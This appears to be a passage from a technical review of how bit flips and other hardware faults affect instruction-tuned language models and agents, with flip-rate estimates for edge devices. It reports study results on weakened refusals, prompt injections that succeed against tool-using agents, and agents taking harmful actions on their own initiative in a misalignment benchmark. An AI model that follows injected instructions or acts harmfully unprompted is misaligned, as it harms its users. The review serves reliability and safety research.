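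Instruction tuning may change the effect of faults in the later layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. On ordinary web text, the two models' activations were similar at every depth, but on instructions they differed in the later layers. Huang and colleagues found that the last few blocks of a tuned Phi model were the most sensitive to faults, but they did not test a base version, so it is unclear whether tuning contributed.

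### What accuracy scores miss

In a multiple-choice test that only compares the model's scores for the listed options, the model never has to write a reply, follow a format or stop generating, so a fault can destroy all three abilities without affecting the result.

An experiment with chosen bit flips shows how large this blind spot can be. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used several search methods to find damaging bits in three base models, then flipped them one at a time. For 60 of the 64 bits that one method picked in Llama-2-7B, the flip made the model's most likely first token something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. A person reading the replies would have seen at once that the model was broken, yet for 63 of the 64 bits, the accuracy score fell by less than half.

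Those two results can both be true only if the score compares the four answer letters and ignores every other token. Llama-2-7B got 47.1% of the questions right without a bit flip, and guessing among four letters gives 25%, so a completely broken model would lose only about 47% of its score. With another search method, at least 14 bits made the model give the same first token, usually "A", on more than half of the questions while accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

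Perplexity on ordinary text has a similar weakness, because a fault that affected only the handling of instructions could leave it almost unchanged.

Written answers show more of a fault's effects, but scoring can still miss a failure. A program that looks for the line "Answer: 36" gives full marks even when the model goes on to produce hundreds of meaningless tokens. Looking for a refusal in the opening words is no more reliable. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped bits in the KV cache of Qwen3-8B and found replies that began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim.

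### Recovering from a wrong token

The argument that instruction tuning protects against faults is that a wrong token need not ruin an answer. A model trained to give useful replies may recover from the error, while a base model may continue from it.

Sun and colleagues found some support for this in a summarization test. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned to write summaries. Under memory faults, the summarizer kept more of its fault-free score. They suggest that training on summaries helps a model keep its sentences fluent and well structured, and they advise practitioners to fine-tune general models partly for this reason.

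That advice goes well beyond the evidence, which is a comparison of one pair of models on one task. Sun and colleagues did not test their explanation. The comparison is also weak evidence about instruction tuning, because neither model appears to be a base model. The general model was the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the summarizer's full name, Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Summarizer, suggests that it started from the same version. The result therefore concerns extra training on a single task after instruction tuning.

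*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) compares tuned models with their actual base versions in a stress test without hardware faults. While a model worked on a problem, the software blocked its top-scoring token whenever that token would have started a new word, and took the next best one. A model about to write "so" might have to write "thus" instead. Harsher versions blocked the top two, four or eight tokens. The software never blocked tokens in the middle of a word, because that destroyed the spelling and, as a result, almost every answer.

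Both versions of each model received the same prompts, with two worked examples. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved without blocking that the model still solved with blocking.

| Model | Base, one token blocked | Tuned, one token blocked | Tuned, eight tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 48 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15 | 45 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25 | 90 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 16 | about 5 |

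With eight tokens blocked, every base model fell below 8%. The tuned Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models did better, even though they had preferred the blocked tokens more strongly, which in a sense made the blocking harder on them. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing from tuning. Kamijo and colleagues read its failed answers and found that it often repeated a fragment until it ran out of space or never gave a final answer. Plain arithmetic mistakes were less common. Tuning did help Llama-3.1-70B, which kept 75% of its normal accuracy under blocking, compared with 36% for the base version, though that test used only 100 problems.

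The advantage also depended on the task. Tuning made little difference on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. On HumanEval, nearly every program failed in both versions, because Python keywords such as "return" have no synonyms. Tool calls also require exact wording, so the ability to rephrase to avoid a missing word may not help a model write them.

Instruction tuning probably helps much less against a computational fault than it does in this test, because blocking interferes at nearly every word, while a fault usually disturbs a single step. Suppose an answer contains 100 forced words, each with the same independent chance of ruining it. If the tuned Qwen2.5-7B solves 48% of the problems, its chance of surviving each forced word is 0.48^(1/100), or 99.3%. For the base version, the figure is 0.08^(1/100), or 97.5%. The tuned model's advantage is therefore 40 percentage points after 100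 forced words, but less than two points after one.

Most faults don't change a single token. If roughly 1–2% of runs change silently, as estimated earlier, tuning would save a few answers per ten thousand random bit flips in a GPU register. This calculation is crude because a fault can produce a far stranger token than the model's second choice, which would make recovery harder and might widen the gap. But it shows that tuning could have a large effect in the stress test and still have a tiny one on real hardware.

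Memory faults weaken the argument further, because blocking leaves the model's calculations intact, while a corrupted weight also disturbs any attempt to recover.

### Losing behaviour to small changes

The opposing argument is that tuning makes fairly small adjustments to a finished model, which small disturbances might undo. A base model learns its behaviour from a huge amount of text, while a refusal may depend on a few thousand training examples.

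Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested this with generic disturbances to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They added random noise to all the weights or to the intermediate results, or quantized the model. They then gave it harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and counted the harmful replies in three ways. For two of the counts, other language models judged the replies: HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3. The third count treated every reply without a typical refusal phrase as harmful. The table gives the results for Llama in percent, along with its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks.

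| Disturbance | Accuracy | Harmful, HarmBench judge | Harmful, Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Strongest weight noise | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Strongest noise in intermediate results | 51.8 | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 |

The 4-bit result is the best evidence that safety behaviour can be unusually fragile. Accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, while harmful replies roughly doubled by two of the three counts and rose by about 70% by the third. The noise results are harder to interpret because noise made the model worse in general. With the strongest noise in the model's intermediate values, perplexity rose from 8.3 to 22.3, and the two judges disagreed widely about how many replies were harmful.

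Qwen2, by contrast, gave no more harmful replies with 4-bit weights than before by any of the three counts. When Liu and colleagues also quantized its intermediate results to four bits, perplexity rose from 7.6 to about 3,200, and the model could barely produce coherent text. The HarmBench judge then classified none of its replies as harmful, but the search for refusal phrases counted all of them as harmful, because harmless gibberish contains no refusals. Any fault experiment that detects refusals by their wording will make the same mistake whenever a bit flip reduces the model's output to gibberish.

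More training can also make the behaviour harder to lose. After 100 further steps of safety training, the strongest weight noise raised Llama's harmful replies by 5 points instead of 14, according to Llama Guard 3. According to the HarmBench judge, the rise shrank only from 6.0 points to 5.3. Liu and colleagues then added ten steps in which they tried small random changes to the weights and adjusted the model according to the results, which brought mostly small further gains.

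These disturbances all differ from a bit flip. Noise and quantization, like tuning, make small changes across many weights, so they can plausibly cancel part of the tuning. A single flip in a BF16 weight usually either has no effect or destroys the model's general ability along with its refusals. To remove only a tuned behaviour, a flip would have to do enough damage to disrupt that behaviour but not enough to destroy general ability.

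Both arguments can be right, because they concern different behaviours. A tuned model might be better than its base version at recovering from a wrong token in a calculation, yet a disturbance that doesn't affect its arithmetic might still stop it from refusing requests it was trained to refuse.

### Faults in agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that calls tools and uses the results to choose its next action. It relies on nearly all the behaviours that tuning adds. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested agents with memory faults. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight. The weight stayed wrong until the run ended, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally.

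The study includes 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 fault-free runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones per task. The tasks come from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model must write commands for smart-home devices in a single reply. In AgentDojo, an agent has several turns to complete office-style tasks, some of which contain prompt injections. In Agentic Misalignment, the model is placed in situations where it could take a harmful action on its own initiative. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the other two were Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

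On HomeBench, the share of exactly correct replies fell from 75.6% without faults to 71.4% with them. Average reply length rose much more, by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Length rose by 31.7% on Agentic Misalignment and by only 5.6% on AgentDojo, where some faulty runs ended early.

A small number of runs caused most of this increase. In these runs, the model repeated a single token until it reached the output limit, which Rubey and colleagues call a token storm. Across the three benchmarks, faults raised the number of output tokens by 38.0%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96.0% of the extra tokens. All the other runs together raised the number by only about 1.5%. The median reply length, which a few extreme runs hardly affect, grew by 3.8% to 16.6%, depending on the benchmark.

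The remaining results differ between models. Where the table gives a pair of figures, the first is the percentage without faults and the second is the percentage with faults. Single figures come from faulty runs only.

| AgentDojo and Agentic Misalignment | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 56.0 → 52.3 | 51.0 → 57.0 | 32.0 → 28.4 |
| Prompt injections that succeeded | 32.7 → 32.5 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 51.3 → 49.7 |
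| Harmful actions | 33.3 → 42.2 | 5.6 → 3.4 | 5.6 → 4.5 |
| Harmful behaviour according to a classifier | 38.9 → 46.7 | 11.1 → 6.7 | 5.6 → 4.5 |
| Token storms | 11.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Malformed tool calls | 11.0 | 61.4 | 2.3 |
| Recovery after a malformed call | 24.4 | 25.9 | 3.3 |

Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed call and completed the task. Some noticed that nothing had changed and issued a correct call, while others found the mistake by comparing their call with the tool's description. No agent recovered from a token storm, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A program that allowed retries could try again, but the model would still have the same corrupted weight.

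In Rubey and colleagues' results, nearly all the extra tokens came from runs with token storms, and none of the AgentDojo runs with a token storm recovered. The extra tokens were therefore mostly generated in runs that failed, although Rubey and colleagues describe them as the overhead of recovery.

The figures for malformed calls and token storms have no fault-free baseline, so they don't show how many of these errors the faults caused. This matters most for Qwen3.8-27B's malformed-call figure of 61.4%, which the paper describes in one place as a share of runs and in another as a share of all tool calls. If the weights were in BF16, only one in eight of the two-bit faults would hit the top exponent bit, and most of the rest would do little. Random faults are therefore unlikely to explain such a high rate, and the model probably makes most of these mistakes without faults too. It also completed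 more tasks with faults than without.

A random fault has no obvious way of making an agent more capable, so that improvement of 6 points may be due to chance. If so, chance could also explain the smaller declines of 3.7 and 3.6 points in the other two models. The rise of 8.9 points in harmful actions for Qwen3.6-27B is also only weak evidence of an effect. The percentages for harmful actions fit 89 or 90 faulty runs per model, and even with 90 fault-free runs for comparison, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. Rubey and colleagues call for "more rigorous statistical analyses" to separate the effect of faults from the ordinary variation between runs.

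On average, faults did not make the agents more open to prompt injection. This comparison uses only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without the fault, so broken runs don't count as successful resistance. But when the researchers took a random fault that had led to a successful injection and repeated it across all the AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%. On tasks involving the messaging program Slack, it rose from 57% to 92%. The agent still completed 58% of its tasks with this fault, compared with 56% without it.

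This single fault is the clearest example of a random flip that weakens a tuned behaviour and leaves general ability intact. Rubey and colleagues chose it because it had already caused a failure, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. The unchanged averages suggest they are rare, and they would also be hard to notice. The researchers also found wrong actions in otherwise normal runs, including a misread number and an unjustified change to a payment. These would be hard to notice too, and the paper gives examples but doesn't count them.

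### Testing tuned models and testing tuning

An experiment on a tuned model alone can't show whether tuning made the model more or less resilient to faults, because the base version might have responded in the same way. Rubey and colleagues had good reason to leave base models out of their agent study, since base models are poor at calling tools. Without that comparison, though, the study can't show whether token storms are a weakness of tuned models or of language models in general.

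Comparing tuned and base models from different families doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues tested tuned Phi and DeepSeek models alongside the base model gemma-7b. These models also differ in size, training data and architecture, any of which could explain a difference in resilience.

| Study | Disturbance | Comparison between versions of one model |
|---|---|---|
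| Sun and colleagues | Random bit flips | Tuned model and a summarizer apparently made from it |
| Huang and colleagues | Random bit flips | None between base and tuned |
| Rubey and colleagues | Random two-bit flips in weights | None between base and tuned |
| Liu and colleagues | Noise and quantization | Tuned model with and without extra safety training |
| Kamijo and colleagues | Blocked tokens | Base and tuned |
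| Wen and colleagues | Random bit flips in weights | Base and tuned, on programming tasks |

The last of these comes closest to testing the effect of tuning under hardware faults. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, injected random bit errors into base and tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They tested both versions on LiveCodeBench programming problems, using the same style of prompt. They also tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. The share of flipped bits ranged from 10^−12 to 10^−4, and they repeated each setting ten times.

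The failures fell into four categories: nonsense tokens, drifting between languages, faulty logic and stopping too early. In the programming tasks, faulty logic was the most common failure up to an error rate of 10^−9. Above that rate, every failed answer consisted of nonsense tokens. Flips in the top exponent bit can explain this sudden change. Each weight has one such bit, so at a rate of 10^−9 about eight of them flip in a model with 8 billion weights, and about one in a model with 1 billion.

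The faulty logic that dominates at very low error rates may have little to do with hardware, since the models also make mistakes without faults. At an error rate of 10^−12, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would have 0.11 flipped bits on average, so about nine runs in ten would contain no fault.

Tuning can make a visible difference only at intermediate fault rates, because very low rates cause too few faults to show an effect and high rates make both the base and tuned versions produce nonsense. Results at intermediate rates depend heavily on chance. At a rate of 10^−10, a model with 8 billion weights has a 55% chance of at least one flip in a top exponent bit, so anywhere from three to eight out of ten runs could easily contain one. If the base and tuned versions receive different random flips, this variation could hide the effect of tuning or create a false one.

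### A matched experiment

A fair test needs the base and tuned versions of one model, the same faults in both and the same tasks. Let B₀ and B₁ be the base version's scores without and with a fault, and T₀ and T₁ the tuned version's scores. The effect of tuning on the damage is then

G = (T₀ − T₁) − (B₀ − B₁)

If G is positive, the tuned version lost more. This comparison is meaningful only if both versions start at the same score. If the tuned version falls from 80% to 76% and the base version from 40% to 38%, G is 2 points, although each version lost a twentieth of its correct answers. Using only questions that both versions answer correctly without a fault avoids this problem, but leaves out the harder questions that only the tuned version can solve.

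Comparing the two versions takes far fewer runs if both are given the same flips. Suppose a flip ruins about 6% of answers in each version, and the researchers want to detect a difference of one percentage point at twice its standard error. With separate random flips, they would need about 4,500 runs per version. With the same flips and questions, they would need about 800 runs per version if the outcomes differed in only 2% of the pairs. They could save more runs by testing each bit position separately, since most randomly chosen bits have almost no effect when flipped.

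Flipping the same bit of the same weight can produce different errors in the base and tuned models. Suppose tuning has moved a BF16 weight from 0.124 to 0.126. The exponent changes at 0.125, so flipping the lowest exponent bit halves the base model's weight to 0.062 and doubles the tuned model's to 0.252. Wang and colleagues note the same problem with 8-bit weights, where each model has its own scale factor. The experiment should therefore flip the same bit in both models to imitate a hardware fault, and separately add the same numerical error to both weights to test whether the tuned model tolerates it better.

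Memory faults are easier to match across the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model than computational faults are. The two versions soon write different text, so a computational fault at the fiftieth token might hit one in the middle of a calculation and the other in its final sentence. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving both versions the same partial answer and injecting the fault at the next token.

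Wang and colleagues' results show why models should be compared on the same kind of task. They flipped the same bits in Llama-2-7B and in vision-language models built on it, which answer questions about images. For 63 of the 64 bits that one search method selected, Llama-2-7B lost less than half of its accuracy, while the vision models lost at least half with each of the 64. The tasks could explain part of this gap, because the language model took a multiple-choice test, where guessing limits the loss, and the vision models had to write their answers.

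The prompt also has to suit both versions. Tuned models expect a chat format with special markers, but *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produces gibberish when given them. That work used plain prompts for the base version and chat prompts for the tuned one, which it acknowledges mixes the effects of tuning and format. A few worked examples in plain text, as in the blocking test, let both versions do the same task. The researchers could then run the tuned version again in its chat format to measure refusals, tool calls and stopping under normal conditions.

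Another control would separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of further training in general. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used such a control when testing whether models can choose at random in given proportions. The error was 0.203 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on trillions of additional tokens of other text but no instructions, scored 0.168, so further training alone did not cause the increase. The error also grew at each successive stage of OLMo-2's tuning. Injecting the same bit flips into the model after each of those stages would show how training on example answers and preference training each affect its resilience.

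## Faults on edge devices that run for weeks

Fault-injection experiments measure what happens once a bit has flipped. A home hub, robot or satellite may keep the same model in memory for weeks, so its risk also depends on how often bits flip and how long they stay wrong. The flip rate is very uncertain; two published figures for low Earth orbit differ by a factor of 480. Whatever the rate, a wrong bit that stays in memory can do far more damage than most experiments allow for.

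### How often bits flip

Bits flip more often at higher altitudes, as in aircraft and satellites, because there is less air above to absorb cosmic radiation. The rate also depends on the type of memory. A model's weights normally sit in DRAM, a computer's main memory. Engineers generally expect fewer flips per bit in modern DRAM than in SRAM, the faster memory on the processor chip, so a rate for one is a poor guide to the other.

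Tedeschi and colleagues quote a rate of about 4.66 × 10^−9 flips per bit per day for a commercial SRAM chip in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, during the quiet part of the solar cycle. For low Earth orbit, they quote about 5 × 10^−10. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Single-Event Upsets in 3D Gaussian Splatting Rendering*, estimate how often bit flips on the ground and in aircraft would ruin a stored three-dimensional scene. The flip rates below follow from the expected times between failures that they list. They describe their rates as order-of-magnitude values from the literature.

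| Environment | Flips per bit per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 2.4 × 10^−11 | Implied by Alpay and Başaran |
| Aircraft at 10 km | 7.2 × 10^−9 | Implied by Alpay and Başaran |
| Low Earth orbit | 2.4 × 10^−7 | Implied by Alpay and Başaran |
| Low Earth orbit | 5 × 10^−10 | SRAM, quoted by Tedeschi and colleagues |
| Geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | 4.66 × 10^−9 | SRAM, quoted by Tedeschi and colleagues |
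| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | up to 10^−2 | Quoted by Tedeschi and colleagues |

Rates from the two sources are hard to combine. Using the aircraft rate from one and the low-orbit rate from the other would give an aircraft 14 times the flip rate of a satellite. The aircraft rate also looks too high for ordinary DRAM. At that rate, a laptop with 16 GB of memory would get about 38 flips per hour of flight, which is hard to reconcile with how well laptops work on planes, even if most of those flips were harmless. The ground rate comes from the same set of values, so it may be too high as well.

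In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google (2025) measured errors directly in a Trillium TPU, an AI chip used in the company's data centres. They placed the chip in a proton beam while it ran a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It made about one silent error per 17 rad of radiation. They model a dose of about 150 rad a year in a well-shielded low orbit, which would mean about nine silent errors a year, or a 52% chance of at least one in 30 days.

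Most of the silent errors came from the chip's logic and SRAM. The tests found one uncorrectable error per 44 rad in the chip's DRAM, which has ECC. That is between three and four a year in that orbit. The hardware reported these errors, and the tests stopped. Nobody knows how many flips the ECC corrected, because the memory's firmware reports those only above a threshold. Even these tests therefore give no flip rate for unprotected DRAM.

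The lower of the two rates for low orbit seems more realistic given the test, at least for SRAM behind heavy shielding. If every flip in unprotected SRAM caused an error, nine silent errors a year would correspond to about 6 MB of SRAM at the lower rate and about 13 KB at the higher rate. A data-centre AI chip has many megabytes of SRAM, so the higher rate could be right only if the chip corrected or masked nearly every flip.

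Some papers repeat much higher figures. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for protecting models on edge GPUs, cites earlier work for 16 million flips a day on a single satellite. At the lower rate for low orbit, a satellite would need 4 petabytes of memory to have that many flips. The figure would fit an extreme solar event, when 200 MB would be enough. *SAVE* also cites a field study of DRAM for an average of 3,900 flips a day on some lower-end devices. Field counts can include repeated failures of one weak cell, so they don't measure the rate of independent transient faults.

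### Protection in phones, boards and vehicles

Edge devices may have ECC inside the memory chips, in the memory controller, or not at all. LPDDR4, a low-power type of memory common in phones, has ECC inside the chip (on-die ECC). With inline ECC, the memory controller stores the check bits in ordinary memory. This suits small boards with no room for extra memory chips, but it takes up capacity and slows some accesses.

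Zheng and colleagues report that manufacturers typically include ECC only in high-end devices and that many off-the-shelf GPUs lack it. They say it uses 10% to 20% more memory and lowers performance by 2% to 3%. On a device with 8 GB, the extra memory is 0.8 to 1.6 GB, and the upper figure is almost enough for a second copy of a 4-bit model with 3 billion weights. They also cite an NVIDIA document on ECC for the DRAM of its DRIVE computers, so at least some vehicle computers offer it.

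NVIDIA's Orin, a widely used chip for robots and vehicles, has a small protected area called a "safety island", which Zheng and colleagues describe as free of bit flips. It has only 5 to 6 MB of memory, while a 4-bit model with 3 billion weights takes up about 1.7 GB. Zheng and colleagues ran all the calculations of a vision model and a robot-control model in an area that small by continually moving data in and out, and each answer took more than 1,000 times as long.

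A chip that supports ECC may run with it switched off. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that some cloud providers leave it off by default on certain GPUs because ECC reduces available memory and speed. The owner of an edge device therefore has to check both the data sheet and the ECC setting.

### The expected number of flips in a month

A short calculation gives the expected number of flips, μ, and the chance of at least one harmful flip, P:

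μ = λBt

P = 1 − exp(−λBtp)

- λ is the flip rate per bit per day.
- B is the number of bits that store the model.
- t is the number of days since the device loaded the weights.
- p is the chance that a random flip is harmful.

If flips occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of harmful flips follows a Poisson distribution with mean μp, so the probability of at least one is P = 1 − exp(−μp). Solar storms change the rate, and a single particle can flip several bits at once, so neither assumption always holds.

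Alpay and Başaran tested a similar formula on their stored scenes, which, like a model's weights, consist of floating-point numbers. They measured the chance that one random flip ruins the image and used it to predict the effect of many flips at once, assuming the flips act independently. The predictions matched the measurements to within sampling error. This result may not carry over to language models, but Chai and colleagues' runs with eight flips in a GPU also fit the assumption of independence.

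In the example below, a model with 3 billion weights runs for 30 days without ECC. None of the example's inputs were measured on an edge device.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| B, BF16 | 4.8 × 10^10 bits | Follows from 16 bits per weight |
| B, 4-bit | 1.35 × 10^10 bits | Follows from blocks of 32 weights with a 16-bit scale factor |
| t | 30 days | Assumed |
| λ, ground | 2.4 × 10^−11 | Assumed, probably too high |
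| λ, low orbit | 5 × 10^−10 | Estimate for SRAM, applied here to DRAM |
| p, BF16 | 1/16 | Assumes that only flips in the top exponent bit do harm, and that they always do |
| p, 4-bit | 1/144 | The same assumption, applied to the scale factors |

For the BF16 model on the ground, μ = 2.4 × 10^−11 × 4.8 × 10^10 × 30, or about 35 flips. About 2.2 of them should be harmful, so P = 1 − exp(−2.2), or 88%. The table also includes a ground rate 100 times lower because the assumed rate may be far too high.

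| Environment | BF16: flips | BF16: chance of harm | 4-bit: flips | 4-bit: chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, assumed rate | 35 | 88% | 10 | 6.5% |
| Ground, rate 100 times lower | 0.35 | 2.1% | 0.1 | 0.07% |
| Low orbit | 720 | nearly 100% | 203 | 75% |

The 4-bit model has less than a third as many flips as the BF16 model, but only one thirty-second as many harmful ones, because the number of harmful bits (Bp) is one per weight in BF16 and one per block of 32 weights in the 4-bit format. Much of this advantage disappears if developers leave the embedding matrix in 16 bits. With a matrix as large as Llama-3.2-3B's, the 4-bit model's chance of harm at the assumed ground rate rises from 6.5% to about 29%.

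At the lower ground rate, about 21,000 of a million home hubs running the BF16 model would have a harmful flip within a month, compared with about 675 if they ran the fully 4-bit model.

The monthly averages for orbit also obscure the higher flip rates during solar storms. During the extreme event in geostationary orbit, the BF16 model would have a harmful flip about every three milliseconds, so reloading the weights would be useless until the storm passed.

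Working ECC changes the result completely. To get past a code that corrects one flip in each 64-bit word, two flips must hit the same word. If they occur independently and the device never repairs the stored data, the expected number of such pairs in the BF16 model is about

(B / 64) × (64λt)² / 2

This gives fewer than one in a million over 30 days on the ground and about 0.0003 in low orbit. Two-bit faults like those Sun and colleagues inject would therefore almost always come from a single particle hitting neighbouring bits. With ECC, most silent errors should instead come from the logic and the SRAM, as they did in the TPU.

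### One fault per answer and a clean reset

Most experiments on language models inject one fault, record the answer and start the next run from a clean state. This works for most computational faults, which end with the calculation. But an error in the KV cache lasts as long as its context, and a wrong weight lasts until the model is reloaded, so any answer before then starts with the fault already present.

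Suppose harmful flips in the weights occur r times a day, each ruins every later answer, and the device reloads its weights after T days. If such flips are rare, the average one strikes halfway through, so the share of ruined answers is about rT/2. In an experiment with a clean reset, a flip can ruin only the answer during which it occurs. If an answer takes a days, which is a tiny fraction of one, that share is ra. The first result is larger than the second by a factor of

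(rT/2) / (ra) = T / (2a)

With 10-second answers and a reload every 30 days, the factor is about 130,000. The flip rate cancels out, so its uncertainty doesn't affect this result. At the assumed ground rate, harmful flips in the BF16 model would not be rare. An exact calculation shows that they would ruin 59% of the month's answers if nobody restarted the device.

Somebody would probably restart a home assistant that produced gibberish, but an unsupervised robot or satellite might run with such a fault for much longer. Bit flips with less obvious effects could also persist for weeks. In Rubey and colleagues' study, for example, a fault made prompt injections more successful while the agent completed its tasks as usual.

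Assuming a single fault is less of a problem than assuming a clean reset. At the assumed ground rate, the BF16 model collects a little over one flip a day, and most flips hit bits that barely matter. Thirty such flips among 3 billion weights should still have little effect, so when the model fails depends mostly on when a flip first hits a top exponent bit. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of single flips and use the formula to estimate the risk over a longer period.

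Wen and colleagues' results suggest how long that period might be. In their experiments, once more than about one bit in a billion had flipped, every failed answer was nonsense. Without a reload, a device would reach that level after 42 days at the assumed ground rate and after two days in low orbit. The level depends on the model's size and number format.

Thirty days is an assumption. A phone that removes an idle model from memory reloads the weights when the user next needs them, which sets t back to zero. A reload helps only if the stored copy is intact. *KVNAND* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design without DRAM that keeps both the weights and the KV cache in flash memory, which performs part of the calculation. Frequent reading can disturb data in flash, and the device reads the weights for every token, so errors can build up with use as well as with time. The device has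 to rewrite the data to remove them.

Because weights stay in memory much longer than the KV cache, an answer is also much more likely to be computed with a corrupted weight than with a new flip in the cache. *Kelle* (Xia and Zhang, 2025), a design for edge hardware, gives the KV cache of Llama-2-7B as 4 GB for 8,192 tokens. At the assumed ground rate, a cache of that size collects about 0.005 flips during a ten-minute conversation. Halfway through the month, the model's 16-bit weights contain about 40 flips.

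### Faults in the KV cache

Flips in the KV cache also do less harm on average than flips in the weights. When Huang and colleagues flipped single bits directly in the cache, accuracy on the ARC question set fell by between 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.78 points for Phi. Flips in the weights during prefill had lowered the same models' accuracy by 1.3 to 1.4 points.

Some layers may be more vulnerable to faults than the averages suggest. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with flips in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with flips in layer 9's. Huang and colleagues suggest that layers differ in how much they contribute to the model's understanding of context. However, both figures are multiples of 1/120, which would fit a test of only 120 runs per layer. If so, each has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and chance could explain much of the gap.

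Deng and colleagues found the same difference between cache and weights when many bits flipped at once. They injected random errors into Llama-3.1-8B and measured the error rate at which accuracy or perplexity became 10% worse. This rate was much lower for the weights than for the cache. They attribute the difference to the softmax, the step in which attention turns its raw scores into shares that add up to one.

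The softmax does not fully explain the cache's resilience. It acts on scores computed from the keys, and the values enter the calculation afterward, so it should protect the keys more than the values. But in Huang and colleagues' test of Phi, accuracy was almost the same with flips in the keys (84.16%) as in the values (84.28%). More of the resilience may come from the way attention combines many tokens. A flipped value belongs to one token in one layer and has little effect if later tokens attend to that token only weakly, whereas a flipped weight affects every token.

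*Kelle* concerns errors from a different source, the leaking cells of embedded DRAM. Xia and Zhang propose storing an edge device's KV cache in this memory, which fits more than twice as much data as SRAM into the same chip area. But the chip must refresh the cells every 45 microseconds to avoid all errors. In their simulations, refreshing took up to 46% of the system's energy, so they refresh the cells less often and accept some wrong bits.

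Xia and Zhang simulated random bit errors in the cache of Llama-2-7B. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by less than 0.1 as long as fewer than one bit in a thousand was wrong. Errors did more damage in the upper eight bits of each number than in the lower eight, and more in tokens that received a lot of attention, so their design refreshes those bits and tokens more often. The table gives accuracy in percent for this adaptive method and for uniform refreshing with the same average error rate.

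| Average refresh interval | ARC-Challenge, uniform | ARC-Challenge, adaptive | PIQA, uniform | PIQA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 ms | 45.31 | 46.26 | 76.83 | 77.44 |
| 1.05 ms | 44.19 | 45.93 | 76.43 | 77.35 |
| 2.06 ms | 38.52 | 39.78 | 74.97 | 75.21 |

Without any of these changes, the model scored 46.33% on ARC-Challenge and 79.11% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The design also stores the weights in 8 bits and removes less important tokens from the cache, so bit errors may not explain the whole loss. With the middle setting, about two bits in a thousand are wrong, nearly 3 million times the share that would flip in 30 days at the assumed ground rate. On such a device, the designer's choice of refresh interval would matter far more than cosmic rays.

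The tolerance that Xia and Zhang report is surprisingly high. Llama-2-7B stores 262,144 numbers in the cache for each token. If one bit in a thousand flips, about 4,200 bits per token are wrong, including about 260 top exponent bits, where flips should disturb the model badly.

The direction of the errors might explain the result. Leakage tends to push a cell towards one state. If that state stands for 0, leakage couldn't turn the top exponent bit of a small number from 0 to 1. Xia and Zhang don't specify the direction of their simulated errors. Since a particle strike can flip a bit either way, their threshold of one in a thousand isn't a safe limit for radiation.

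### Cached system prompts

Part of the KV cache can last much longer than a conversation. Many applications begin every conversation with the same system prompt, so the software can compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, stores them in blocks of 16 tokens and doesn't check them for errors. A bit flip in one of these blocks can affect every later conversation that reuses the block.

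Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped bits in the KV cache of Qwen3-8B. The system prompt filled six cache blocks, and each of the 2,400 trials flipped one bit of a random BF16 number among the stored values. The share of replies that changed ranged from 20% for the lowest mantissa bit to 92% for the top exponent bit. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions almost never produced gibberish, but flips in the top exponent bit did so in 127 of 150 trials.

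Many of the changes were harmless. In one reply, the example atom names changed from "Hydrogen" and "Helium" to "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen". Requests with a different system prompt were unaffected in all 120 trials that included them.

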